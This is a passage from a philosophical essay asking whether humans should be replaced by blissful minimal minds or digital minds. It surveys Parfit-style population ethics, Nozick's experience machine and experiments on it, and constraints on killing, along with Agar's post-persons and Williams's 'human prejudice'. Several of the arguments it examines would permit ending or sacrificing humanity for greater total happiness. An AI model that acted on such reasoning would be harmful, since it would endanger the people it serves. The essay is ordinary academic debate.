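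Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) calculate in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that if each of the roughly 10¹⁹ insects can feel a millionth as much pleasure and pain as a human, their combined capacity equals that of ten trillion humans, more than a thousand times the number alive. Sebo elsewhere takes seriously the view that every being that matters morally has an equal stake in life. If that is true and ants matter, it doesn't take large numbers of them to outweigh a human. Someone who can steer a runaway trolley towards either two ants or a human stranger should apparently steer it towards the human.

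Sebo extends the argument to beings that probably feel nothing. Even if each microbe has an extremely small chance of being sentient, and would feel extremely little if it were, enough microbes could have more expected well-being than all humans and insects. He calls this "Pascal's bugging", after a puzzle in which a mugger promises a victim ever larger rewards until even a minute chance of getting one seems worth the money. As with the gamble on hedonium, people can avoid this conclusion by ignoring very small probabilities, but they then need to explain which probabilities are small enough to ignore.

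Sebo doesn't think that people should start breeding ants. Nobody knows yet how to make insects' lives good, and most insects die soon after hatching. Humans may also need to survive for a long time to spread well-being beyond Earth, but this is a reason to preserve humanity only while humans are useful for that purpose. Sebo expects that if people could fill space with either living creatures or solar-powered networks of happy artificial minds, the artificial minds would be far more numerous and better off. He imagines that utilitarians would begin with a mixture of the two and might later concentrate on the artificial minds.

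Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that certain widely held principles, if correct, would mean giving humans much lower priority. One of them is tempted to accept this, while the other would rather change the principles. They also warn against the convenient compromise of placing humans above some threshold of moral status and insects below it. It would be suspicious if the last important threshold happened to lie just below humans, with no higher one for a machine to reach.

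### Minimal minds might be very happy

Everyone in Parfit's population Z has a life that is only just worth living. A minimal mind's life is simple, but it need not be barely good. If pleasure is what makes a life good, a mind with no memory or language could have a better life than any human. People who reject the Repugnant Conclusion because they care more about the quality of lives than their number may therefore find that the minimal minds' lives are better as well as more numerous.

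Tännsjö imagines a world A of ten billion blue whales, who swim about eating krill and are never hungry or worried. Each enjoys 1,000 units of happiness over its life. World Z contains billions and billions of ordinary people, whose anxieties and disappointments leave them with 1 unit each. If A is always better than Z, whatever kinds of beings live in them, then the whale world is better than the human one. Tännsjö doubts that anyone would find it repugnant to prefer the human world. He concludes that the intuition against Z depends on details of the example and isn't good evidence against the total view. This seems too quick because, as he admits, a single A world that no Z world could beat would refute the Repugnant Conclusion. But the example does show that rejecting that conclusion doesn't always mean favoring humans.

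The table below compares Huemer's world A with three possible populations of 100 million minimal minds. The levels are invented.

| Population | Sum | Average | Score with a critical level of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million humans at 100 | 100 million | 100 | 90 million |
| 100 million minds at 3 | 300 million | 3 | −700 million |
| 100 million minds at 50 | 5 billion | 50 | 4 billion |
| 100 million minds at 200 | 20 billion | 200 | 19 billion |

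The average view ranks humans above the first two groups of minds but below the blissful ones. It wouldn't necessarily favour filling the universe with blissful minds, because a single mind at 201 would have a higher average than 100 million at 200. But if the average includes everyone who has ever lived, the less happy lives of the past pull it down, and the best way to raise it is to create as many of the happiest possible minds as resources allow. That is close to Bostrom's scenario.

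A critical level protects humans even less, since minds only half as happy as people easily outscore them. Raising the level to 60 would exclude those minds, but the blissful ones would still score 14 billion to the humans' 40 million. Humans would outscore the blissful minds only if the level were above about 201, and at that level every human life in the table would make the world worse.

These levels describe whole lives, so it matters how long each mind lasts. A mind that feels ecstasy for one minute before someone deletes it may have a lifetime total below 10, and a critical-level view would count its life as a loss. The builder could avoid this by keeping each mind running longer. The view subtracts the critical level of 10 from each life's total, so a fixed amount of pleasure adds the most value when it goes to as few individuals as possible. The view would then favour a few enormous,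 long-lived minds that resemble Nozick's utility monster.

Diminishing-value views don't reliably favour humans either. Ng's and Hurka's versions rank large populations much as the average view does, so they also rank the blissful minds higher. Rachels and Temkin's view might be even less favourable to humans, because if no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy, and human pleasures are mostly mild, a few ecstatic minds could be better than any number of people.

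Narveson's view does protect the people who are alive now. If nobody builds the minds, nobody is worse off for not existing, while people who died to make room for them would be worse off. This holds however happy the minds would be. But it protects living people and not humanity. If everyone chose to have no children and left the world to machines, the change need not be worse for anyone. And once the minds exist, their interests count as well. (The other theories rank outcomes, and none of those rankings gives anyone permission to kill.)

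Perfectionism could give us a reason not to replace humans with minds that feel only pleasure, because many of the best things in life would be lost even if those minds were in ecstasy. But a hedonist can't use this argument, since hedonists value Mozart only for the pleasure his music gives. The argument also fails if more complex digital minds can have the best things in life too.

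## Is pleasure all that makes a life good?

If hedonism is true, only more pleasure could improve the life of a mind that feels nothing but pleasure. For several decades, many philosophers thought that a single thought experiment had refuted hedonism. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, lists 28 writers who stated or implied this, and says they are only a sample.

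### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were really writing a great novel or making a friend. You could pick your experiences from a library, two years at a time. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside. In his 1989 version, the choice is for the rest of your life.

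Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in, and with good reason. People want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor cowardly, just an "indeterminate blob". And many people want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans can build. He then imagined other machines that would supply some of what was missing. One would make you brave or kind before you plugged in, and another would produce in the world whatever results you would have produced. He found these disturbing too, because they would live our lives for us.

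If only the way a life feels from the inside matters, you have no reason to refuse the experience machine. So if you have a reason, something else matters. But the fact that people would refuse doesn't prove that they have a good reason to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Experience Machine* points out that most people also value wealth, but that doesn't mean anyone who doesn't is making a mistake. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Most people want contact with reality for its own sake, and perhaps the best explanation is that such contact is good for them. This version fails if something else explains the refusals better.

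Nozick also gave an example without a machine. A man takes pride in his art and enjoys his family life, but critics secretly mock his work, his wife has affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out. Few people would want such a life for their children, however good it feels, and a fear of being hooked up to a machine can't explain why.

### How hedonists reply

Some hedonists argue that the desire for pleasure leads people to refuse the machine. Matthew Silverstein claimed that all our other desires, including the desire for reality, come from the desire for pleasure. Someone who has learned that delusions usually end badly might refuse even one that never will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the refusals are evidence against this theory of motivation, since people are turning down the more pleasant option. It finds a weaker version more plausible, in which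 some people refuse because they find plugging in distressing, just as some people avoid the dentist.

Others reply that people don't accept the terms of the example, because they worry that the machine will break down or that their families need them. Weijers found signs of such worries in about a third of the people who refused to plug in. Guido Löhr, who also tested philosophers, judged that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had imagined the case wrongly in some way, compared with 39% of other people. People may also refuse for moral reasons. Even a hedonistic utilitarian might stay outside so that she could persuade others to plug in.

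Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* bases hedonism on the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects how the being's experiences feel. If that is right, the deceived man is no worse off than a man whose family really loves him. But the principle doesn't imply hedonism, because someone could accept it and still think that understanding a proof or being moved by a tragedy is a good experience for reasons other than its pleasantness.

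### What the experiments found

Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested whether people refuse the machine because they value reality or because they are attached to the life they have. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine they had been in a machine all along. *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes the scenario, in which an official apologises and explains that someone else should have been connected. The students could stay connected, with no memory of the conversation, or go back to their real lives. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that some were told nothing about their real lives, some that they were inmates of a maximum security prison, and some that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

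Weijers gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. Some read Nozick's original, while others judged what was best for Boris, a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed himself much more in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, asked people recruited online about a version in which Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in reality.

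| Experiment | Alternative to the machine | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Real life, not described | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard | Real life in prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Real life as a rich artist | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Own ordinary life (Nozick's case) | 79 | 16% |
| Weijers | A less enjoyable real life for Boris | 77 | 55% |
| Rowland | An equally happy real life for Boris | 81 | 10% |

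De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they are used to, real or not, which would be status quo bias. He still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025). His results give it only moderate support. The prison case is a poor test because a person can value reality a great deal and still not want to be in prison for it. The other two groups differ by one student, and with 24 people in each group, chance alone could shift a result by about 20 percentage points. He also didn't ask anyone Nozick's original question, so there is no direct comparison. And about half of the students who knew nothing about their real life chose it over the only life they remembered, which is hard to explain by status quo bias.

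Weijers found that support for the machine was 16 percentage points higher with a cleaned-up version of the choice than with Nozick's original. Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself raised it by another 12 points, and giving the stranger a past divided between machine and reality added 12 more. The divided past dealt most directly with the status quo, but it accounts for less than a third of the total increase, although choosing for a stranger may also reduce the bias. Weijers concluded that his final scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters. This seems right, since 55% of 77 students is a majority by only a few people.

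Rowland makes the more basic objection that people could choose the machine for Boris while believing that reality matters too, because his life there was "vastly more enjoyable". When the two lives were equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality. They couldn't answer that the lives were equally good, but Rowland asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people give up no happiness for contact with reality in this case, so even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure counts has a reason to take the real life, in case they are wrong. Rowland's experiment therefore shows that people think reality is worth something, but it doesn't show how much.

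Part of what people value in reality may be the other people in it. In his workshop slides *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) reports that 42% of 140 people recruited online thought they should accept a place in a machine. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% thought they should accept. In experiments by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 29% chose a machine, 53% chose a pill that would give them pleasant experiences, and 89% chose a pill that would improve their overall functioning. Neither pill would cut people off from the world, so these results fit Nozick's view at least as well as the hedonist's. But people may also find pills less alarming than machines.

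Based on these results, most people probably want something besides pleasure but would trade a good deal of it for enough pleasure. That isn't enough to defeat the hedonium argument. In the earlier example, ten people produce 10 units of happiness an hour, while minimal minds using the same power produce 200,000. If pleasure in a minimal mind is worth only a hundredth of the same pleasure in a human life, the minds' total falls to 2,000. If reality, friendship and the rest also make each human life ten times as good as its pleasure alone would, the humans' total rises to 100, which is still only a twentieth of the minds' total. To reject hedonium on these grounds, someone has to hold that pleasure alone is worth almost nothing, or that no amount of it can outweigh the other goods.

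### From the machine to the minimal mind

The experience machine differs from hedonium because it gives its users a rich imagined life, whereas a minimal mind has only the feeling of pleasure. So someone who would plug in to experience writing a novel may still think a minimal mind's life is worthless. Some objections to the machine don't apply to a minimal mind. It has no beliefs, so it isn't deceived, and it hasn't given up a real life or abandoned a family. But Nozick's complaint that a person in the machine has no particular character applies even more to a minimal mind.

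Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argues that Nozick's machine is a bad test of hedonism because it lets people pursue goals such as truth and beauty as well as pleasure. Inglis instead describes a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant high, like that of heroin, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% of participants at a Chinese university agreed that this was a good future that we should want to achieve.

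This is the closest thing to a survey about hedonium, and the result is lopsided, but it is less clear what the other 94.7% were rejecting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some may have pictured the constant high as boring or disgusting, which it wouldn't be for those who felt it. A question about what "we" should achieve also invites moral judgements. Someone might think the bliss would be very good for everyone who had it and still object to connecting people who never asked for it.

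A long-running argument about oysters avoids that objection, because nobody is converted into anything. In a book published in 1927, the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a million years of a life full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure with the life of a barely conscious, oyster-like creature that feels very slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart held that if the creature's life went on for long enough, it would be worth more than the excellent one. He expected some moralists to find this repugnant, but didn't think their repugnance showed it was false. He wasn't a hedonist, since he counted several things besides pleasure as good. His conclusion requires only that a small amount of good, added up for long enough, exceeds any finite amount.

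Roger Crisp turned the comparison into a choice in his 1997 book on John Stuart Mill. You are a soul waiting to be born, and an angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster. Haydn is successful, popular and cheerful, and dies at 77. The oyster feels only a mild pleasure, like that of someone floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's as long as you like. If Haydn enjoys 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster 1, the oyster's total is greater after 77,000 years, but most people still want to be Haydn.

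A hedonist can reply that nobody can picture 77,000 years of anything, and that people who imagine life as an oyster can't help imagining boredom, which an oyster's mind is too simple to feel. But boredom doesn't seem to be the only reason people reject the oyster's life, since many would still turn it down after hearing this reply. A minimal mind might also feel ecstasy instead of mild comfort, and choosing between Haydn's life and 77 years of ecstasy is harder.

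Mill wanted to explain the preference for Haydn while remaining a hedonist. He held that some pleasures are higher than others, and that one pleasure is much higher than another if people who know both wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other. On this view, the pleasure of composing a symphony could outweigh the oyster's comfort however long the oyster lived. Nozick complained that nobody had adequately explained the distinction, or said whether enough of a lower pleasure could make up for a higher one.

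Mill's view also faces a dilemma. If composing is better because it feels better, a builder can try to produce that feeling directly, without the composing. If it is better for some other reason, pleasure isn't the only good. Mill's test is also hard to apply here, because nobody has been both a human and a minimal mind. Someone who had tried direct brain stimulation would come closest to being a judge, but they might choose it out of craving, without enjoying it more.

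In an essay first published in 1961, J. J. C. Smart drew on experiments with rats to imagine people who spend their time pressing buttons to send current through electrodes in their own brains. These people are contented, yet most of us wouldn't want to call them happy. Smart explained this by saying that "happy" is partly a word of approval. When we call someone happy, we say that they are contented and enjoying themselves, but we are also pleased at the thought of being in that state ourselves. If he is right, people who deny that a minimal mind is happy may be reporting their own attitude rather than something missing from the mind's experience. This explains why people are reluctant to use the word, but it doesn't show whether that attitude is correct.

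Smart also observed that utilitarians ordinarily have other reasons to prefer complex pleasures. Poetry holds people's interest longer than simple games do, and it may make them more useful to others. These reasons would not apply in a universe of hedonium, where a machine keeps the pleasure going and nobody needs to be useful.

### What if something else makes a life good?

According to one rival to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Most people want to live in the real world, so on this account the experience machine would be bad for them, though good for the minority who want to plug in.

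A minimal mind that wanted nothing would have no well-being on this account. But Nozick defined a pleasure as a feeling that someone wants at least partly for how it feels. By that definition, any mind that feels pleasure has at least one satisfied desire. If well-being is the proportion of desires that are satisfied, the minimal mind scores 100%, higher than any human. If it is the sum of satisfied desires, weighted by their strength, the builder should create as many strong and easily satisfied desires as possible. To exclude minimal minds, the account has to count only desires of a more demanding kind, such as a person's plans for her life as a whole.

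Another rival view holds that several things are good for people whether or not they want them. The list usually includes knowledge, friendship and achievement, and often pleasure. Whether this view rules out hedonium depends on how the items combine. Suppose the list contains only pleasure, knowledge and friendship. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that 2,000 watts can support one person, 200,000 minimal minds, or 100 digital minds that each use as much power as a human brain and live exactly as well as the person.

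| | Pleasure, knowledge, friendship (each) | Total if the goods add | Total if the goods multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 50, 20, 30 | 100 | 30,000 |
| 200,000 minimal minds | 5, 0, 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 100 digital minds | 50, 20, 30 | 10,000 | 3,000,000 |

If the goods simply add up, adding other goods to the list doesn't rule out hedonium, because pleasure is still on the list and takes few resources to produce. If they multiply, a life that entirely lacks any one of them is worth nothing, so hedonium is worthless. But multiplication is too harsh, because it also makes a cheerful, learned hermit's life worth nothing.

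A milder approach counts pleasure only when it is a response to something worth enjoying. Nozick ended his later discussion with a similar thought, that people want a life and a self that "happiness is a fitting response to". This approach would count the hermit's pleasure in his books but exclude pleasure that isn't about anything. But if any truth is worth enjoying, the builder could meet this condition by giving each mind one simple fact to delight in, such as that two and two make four.

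The rival accounts can rule out replacing humans with hedonium, but only in versions that require a good life to contain more than a feeling and some trivial object for it. None of those versions rules out replacing a person with the 100 digital minds in the table. Each of these minds is no happier, wiser or better loved than the person, but the same power supports more of them. The case for replacement would be even stronger if they also had the deeper friendships that Shulman and Bostrom imagined.

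Digital minds could meet Nozick's demand for contact with reality, since they need not live in an illusion. They could run telescopes and laboratories, and their friends would be as real as they were. Nozick thought that even people who shared one illusion would be somewhat better off than people alone in separate ones, though still not well off.

Someone could reply that human friendship or human knowledge has a value that no machine can match. This would protect humans, but it needs an argument, because most of the reasons people give for valuing friendship, such as loyalty and being understood, don't depend on what the friends are made of. A more promising reply may be that individuals aren't interchangeable. Parents whose child dies don't think that a happier child born to another family makes up for it, even if they agree that the other child's life is better. An improved account of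 well-being wouldn't capture their loss, because it would only describe how good each life is.

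## If the outcome would be better, would it be right to harm people for it?

Suppose that a universe of minimal minds, or of digital minds with friends and laboratories, would be better than one with humans in it. Someone with the power to create it would still have to decide whether to do so, and everyone else would have to decide whether to let them. A total hedonistic utilitarian would answer both questions by comparing the total pleasure minus suffering in each outcome. Many other people think that morality also limits what anyone may do to bring about a better outcome, and sometimes allows people to choose a worse one.

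### Killing

A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to get organs for five others, even though it is better for one person to die than for five. Someone who believes this can also believe that it would be wrong to kill eight billion people to make room for hedonium, even if the outcome would be better. This constraint on killing also rules out Knutsson's case of killing everyone in a paradise for a slight gain.

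Utilitarians find such constraints puzzling. If killing is so terrible, it seems strange to forbid one killing that would prevent five others. A defender can answer that a constraint against killing isn't a requirement to minimize the number of killings. The patient's claim against her surgeon still holds when other people are in danger.

This answer is harder to defend when the stakes are enormous, because few people think the constraint is absolute. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, discusses what the philosopher Jeff McMahan calls "supreme emergencies". If a nuclear reactor is about to destroy a town, it may be acceptable to sacrifice a few of the plant's workers to stop it. A utilitarian can then say that if we may break the constraint to save one town, we should surely break it for a hundred billion galaxies full of bliss.

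Agar contrasts emergencies with "supreme opportunities", in which killing would produce a great benefit instead of preventing a great harm. People seem much less willing to make exceptions for opportunities than for emergencies. The rules on medical experiments, for example, protect human subjects even when breaking those rules might bring enormous benefits. Creating hedonium would be an opportunity, since minds that don't exist yet are in no danger. So someone can accept the sacrifice of the plant workers and still hold that no amount of new happiness justifies killing anyone.

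The distinction is weaker than it seems. A new drug prevents deaths, so the forbidden experiments could also count as responses to an emergency. The minds might also already exist. Suppose a company has built a billion happy digital minds and will have to delete them this winter unless it gets the electricity that keeps 10,000 townspeople alive. Both groups face an emergency, and the minds outnumber the people by 100,000 to one.

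A constraint on killing may not apply here, because the company could buy the electricity. If it outbids the town and people freeze, it hasn't killed them in the way a poisoner would. Most people would think outbidding the town was wrong, but they would need a different rule to explain why, such as a duty to leave others enough to live on.

### Ending humanity without killing anyone

A constraint on killing doesn't rule out humanity ending peacefully. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would be gone in a little over a century, and someone who wanted to build hedonium could then use everything people left behind. If the hedonium minds could last for a billion years, waiting 120 years would lose only about one eight-millionth of their happiness. A strict utilitarian would still object to the delay because the loss is large in absolute terms, but someone who accepts both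 the total view and a constraint on killing could get almost everything the utilitarian wants.

Other constraints do rule out many ways of bringing this about. Secretly sterilising everyone would kill no one, but it would wrong billions of people. Conklin (2023) notes in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?* that state policies to discourage births are often coercive, and mentions India's mass sterilisation programme in the 1970s and China's one-child policy. Without coercion, a few thousand people who wanted children could keep humanity going, so the peaceful route would work only if practically everyone could be persuaded to take it.

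Suppose everyone did agree. Someone who still thinks this would be a mistake can't point to a victim, so they need a reason to value humanity that goes beyond the claims of individual people. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) describes one from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. If someone could build a more magnificent Great Pyramid, but only by destroying the original and using the same spot, Cohen's view gives them a reason to leave the original alone. A family might also keep a worn-out table because a relative they loved had built it. Cohen thought both kinds of reason applied to humans, because they are valuable creatures and because they "are us".

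Cohen admitted that a large enough gain could outweigh this bias, and that it would then be fitting to celebrate the gain and lament the loss. If hedonium is as valuable as the total view implies, the gain would be enormous. So his view may imply only that people should be sad about the change.

### Harming a person and failing to create one

Killing a person deprives someone of something, but failing to build a happy mind doesn't, because nobody exists who misses out. Conklin thinks this difference matters on views in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, which base duties on the good of rational beings who exist or will exist. People probably have no duty to create anyone on these views, but on utilitarian views they may well have a duty to create beings who can feel more pleasure than humans can.

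Utilitarians often reply that most people think it would be wrong to have a child who would suffer terribly from birth to death. That child doesn't exist yet either, so if its misery counts against creating it, it seems that a happy child's happiness should count in favour. A defender can say that the miserable child, once born, would have a complaint, while a happy child who is never conceived would not. This explains why nobody has a duty to have children. But if happiness never counts in favour of creating anyone, then even a small risk of misery is a reason against having any child, and no amount of likely happiness for the child can balance it.

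Agar's main argument is about beings whose moral claims are stronger than ours. He uses "moral status" to mean how far a being is entitled to good treatment and protection from harm. A person has a higher status than a sheep, and a sheep has a higher status than a rock. Agar infers from these three levels that there is probably a fourth, higher level, which would belong to "post-persons" who could reason far better than any human.

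He supposes that post-persons would be perfectly fair and would take from humans only what their status entitled them to, but this could still be a great deal. People conduct lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and post-persons might be entitled to do the same to people. They might even want to use the matter in human bodies for thinking. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, describes the worry as a loss of "immunity to permissible harm". A woman who had not changed could lose some of her protection merely because post-persons had come into existence.

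According to Agar, humans would have a right to complain about the decision to create post-persons, but not about these sacrifices once post-persons existed. Nobody has a duty to create such morally needy beings, and people can avoid having to meet their needs by not creating them.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that post-persons could rightly use humans in this way. Agar considers two explanations of why it is wrong for scientists to sacrifice some people to benefit others. It might be because people are capable of practical reasoning, or because nobody involved has a higher status. He prefers the second, since people feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys to help humans. But the first explains these cases equally well, because carrots and monkeys aren't capable of practical reasoning in the sense he has in mind. If the first is correct, it would still be wrong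 to sacrifice humans even if post-persons existed.

The idea that nobody has a duty to create such beings applies equally to Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries, who would have strong claims to resources simply because they gain so much from them. It therefore doesn't depend on a fourth level of moral status. A utilitarian will reject the idea, since on the total view satisfying a need makes the world better, which can give people a reason to create the need.

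Conklin argues that any duty to create digital minds is outweighed by the threat to their survival and ours, because manufacturing ever more of them would damage the environment and use up the rare metals they depend on. A utilitarian might accept this argument. But if a supply of metal could support happy minds for only a thousand years, the fact that it would run out is no reason to give up those years. The threat to humans is a better reason not to create the minds, though a utilitarian will count it as one harm among others.

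### Giving your own life extra weight

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler argued that people are morally permitted to give their own lives and projects more weight than these have from an impartial point of view, so they needn't always bring about the best outcome. For example, a violinist may keep practising even if she could do more good by raising money for charity.

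The simplest way to apply this is to multiply people's own interests by some weight. A weight of a thousand would be too small in the earlier example, where minimal minds produced 20,000 times as much happiness as people did with the same power. People would need a weight of at least 20,000 to be allowed to refuse. In Bostrom and Haggstrom's dispute over the Milky Way, the weight would have to be more than 10²¹. Someone with that weight would be allowed to choose a sip of coffee over the lives of everyone else on Earth.

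Permitting a person to keep her life doesn't forbid anyone else to take it, even if a defender gives up the multiplication and says that her life is hers to keep or give away. Scheffler accepted the permission but wasn't convinced by the arguments for constraints on harming others. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that, without constraints, the permission would also let people harm others for their own ends. If the project someone cares about most is building hedonium, the permission even gives that project extra weight.

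If a world without humans would be better and no constraint forbids childlessness, people might seem to have a duty to stop having children. The permission to put some personal projects ahead of the general good is more useful against this argument for peaceful extinction, since raising a family is one of the clearest examples of such a project. Here too, though, the permission would have to hold however much better the world without humans would be.

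### The right to resist

Suppose someone is about to kill all humans and replace them. If a moral constraint forbids the killing, the victims may defend themselves as they would against any other murderer. If there is no such constraint and the new world really would be better, a utilitarian must say that successful resistance would be wrong.

Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who favours human enhancement, discussed a case of this kind in 2010, and Grau (2016) quotes his answer in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Savulescu thinks self-interest and morality are separate sources of reasons, so a soldier may have a moral duty to die for his country and still have stronger reason overall to desert. Likewise, people could have good reason to fight beings who were going to kill them to make the world better.

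Grau objects that Savulescu defends resistance only by leaving morality behind. Self-interest also justifies too little. It might justify a young man fighting for his life, but not an old woman giving up her last few years to protect other people's grandchildren. If she is right to fight, it must be because the attackers are wronging those children, or because she owes the children a loyalty that she doesn't owe the attackers.

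### Williams on the point of view of the universe

The best-known defence of this kind of loyalty is *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, published after his death in 2003. Williams argues that it is not a mistake to care more about human beings just because they are human.

Sidgwick appealed to the point of view of the universe. Williams denied that there is one. If he is right, humans are neither important nor unimportant from a cosmic point of view. He thought that people who feel crushed by the size of the universe confuse failing a test of cosmic significance with there being no such test. Humans are important from the human point of view, and when people put humans first, they need only mean that humans matter more to them.

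Critics call this attitude speciesism and compare it to racism. They say that "it's a human being" is no better a reason than "he's white". Peter Singer, the most prominent critic, thinks killing a person is especially serious because of her mental powers, such as self-awareness and rationality, and not because of her species.

Williams asks why those powers should matter when being human doesn't. If they matter because people value them, people also value human beings. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send all the help they can without asking how rational the victims are. If the critic replies that it is simply better for the universe to contain rational beings, he has gone back to the cosmic point of view. So has anyone who thinks it simply better for humans to flourish than for insects, which Williams considered among the most amazing products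 of evolution.

*Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice"*, a set of teaching notes, gives a good reply to this. Someone can judge from an ordinary human point of view that humans are *not* more important, and can start ethics from the badness of suffering without attributing any opinion to the universe. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* adds that rescuers might send less help if they knew the person in the fire was in a permanent vegetative state, so individual capacities do make a difference.

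This reply shows that impartial people needn't be confused, contrary to what Williams suggests. But it leaves them without the special authority they might have claimed. Someone who wants to replace humanity with happier beings can appeal to values that some humans hold, and other humans can object on the basis of their own values.

### The observer who feels everything

Utilitarians sometimes explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer who knows everything and cares equally about everyone. One of Williams's two objections is that even if this observer could tell us which outcome was better, we would still need to know what we should do about it. For example, animals cause each other a great deal of suffering, but Williams thought it crazy to conclude that people should police nature. McMahan, whom Grau quotes, was inclined to accept something like that conclusion and wrote that we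 have reason to want all carnivorous species to become extinct.

The other objection is about what the observer's life would be like. The observer has to feel every creature's pain as vividly as we feel our own. Williams thought this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who grasped all that suffering and acted on it would annihilate the planet if they could. He concluded that human beings have to care more about some suffering than about the rest to stay sane, and that doing so isn't a defect.

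Singer and Savulescu both replied that Williams had refuted only negative utilitarianism. Their observer would also feel all the pleasure in the world, and Singer thought only an extreme pessimist would expect such an observer to want the planet destroyed. Grau answers that the observer would be in such torment that the pleasure would be little consolation. He compares this to a scene in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha says he would not agree to make everyone happy if it required torturing one child to death.

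Grau may be right about how a human would react, but this is weak evidence about which outcome is better. A nurse who has spent a week treating burns may want the world to end, but we wouldn't rely on her judgement then about whether her patients' lives were worth living. The thought experiment also has an awkward result for hedonium, because an observer who felt everything in a universe of blissful minds would feel no pain and would presumably find it much easier to bear than ours. If the observer's feelings were a good guide to action, which Williams would deny, they would be a reason to make the replacement.

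### The wiser aliens

Williams also imagines intelligent aliens arriving on Earth who, unlike other animals, can ask us to justify how we treat them. If they are hostile and plan to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down.

In the harder case, the aliens are kind and reasonable, and have been much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects people to divide into collaborators, including the utilitarians, and resisters. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to humanity, much as people in a small nation might appeal to national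 loyalty when a larger one wants to absorb it.

Finally, the aliens might conclude that human prejudices are incurable and that things here will never improve until humans are gone. Williams doesn't claim that wise aliens would think this, or that everyone who believes in universal moral principles would have to agree. But he doesn't see how those people could be sure that their reluctance to agree wasn't just another self-serving prejudice. He thinks "Which side are you on?" is the only question left.

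Singer replied that he was on the side that does what is right. Grau quotes him as saying that it is far-fetched to imagine a fair and well-informed judge deciding that humanity had to be removed, but that if the judge were correct, people should reject the tribal instinct to put their own species first. Savulescu was less direct, but wrote that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

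If the aliens are right, Singer's answer is hard to fault, since he is only saying that people should do what they should do. But the resisters needn't accept that the aliens are right. They can agree that the aliens' outcome would be better but deny that this makes the killing right, because a moral constraint forbids it. They can also say that what is right depends partly on loyalty. Williams's question seems to leave only a choice of sides because he has set aside the ordinary objection that the aliens are about to kill billions of innocent people.

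### Could the same words defend racism?

Saying "I'm loyal to my species" sounds uncomfortably like saying "I'm loyal to my race". Williams thought people defend the two attitudes differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they rarely stopped at "he's black", and made false claims about intelligence or character. People who favour humans often give "it's a human being" as their whole reason, and don't need a further claim that could turn out to be false.

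Savulescu objects that this is an accident of history, since racists could also have treated race as a basic reason that needed no support. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and notes that Williams admitted favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference. That admission seems to concede the main point. A racist who gave up all his false beliefs and kept only his preference for white people would be more honest, but his preference would be no more acceptable.

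Defenders of loyalty therefore need to say which loyalties are acceptable. Suppose your brother is drowning on one side of a pier and two strangers are drowning on the other, and you can only save people on one side. Pugh and colleagues think it may be permissible to save your brother. But sharing a stranger's race or sex wouldn't justify saving that stranger instead of two others. One explanation is that a relationship can justify favouring someone only if the relationship itself is valuable. Most humans have never met each other, so defenders of loyalty to humanity need to explain what is valuable about the connection between all humans.

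In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his doctoral supervisor, McMahan makes two objections. He thinks that belonging to the same species is a weak connection, much more like belonging to the same race than like being parent and child. He also thinks that special relationships affect our reasons to help people much more than they affect our reasons not to harm them. A father has a stronger reason to feed his own child than to feed a stranger's, but his reason not to kill the stranger's child is about as strong as his reason not to kill his own.

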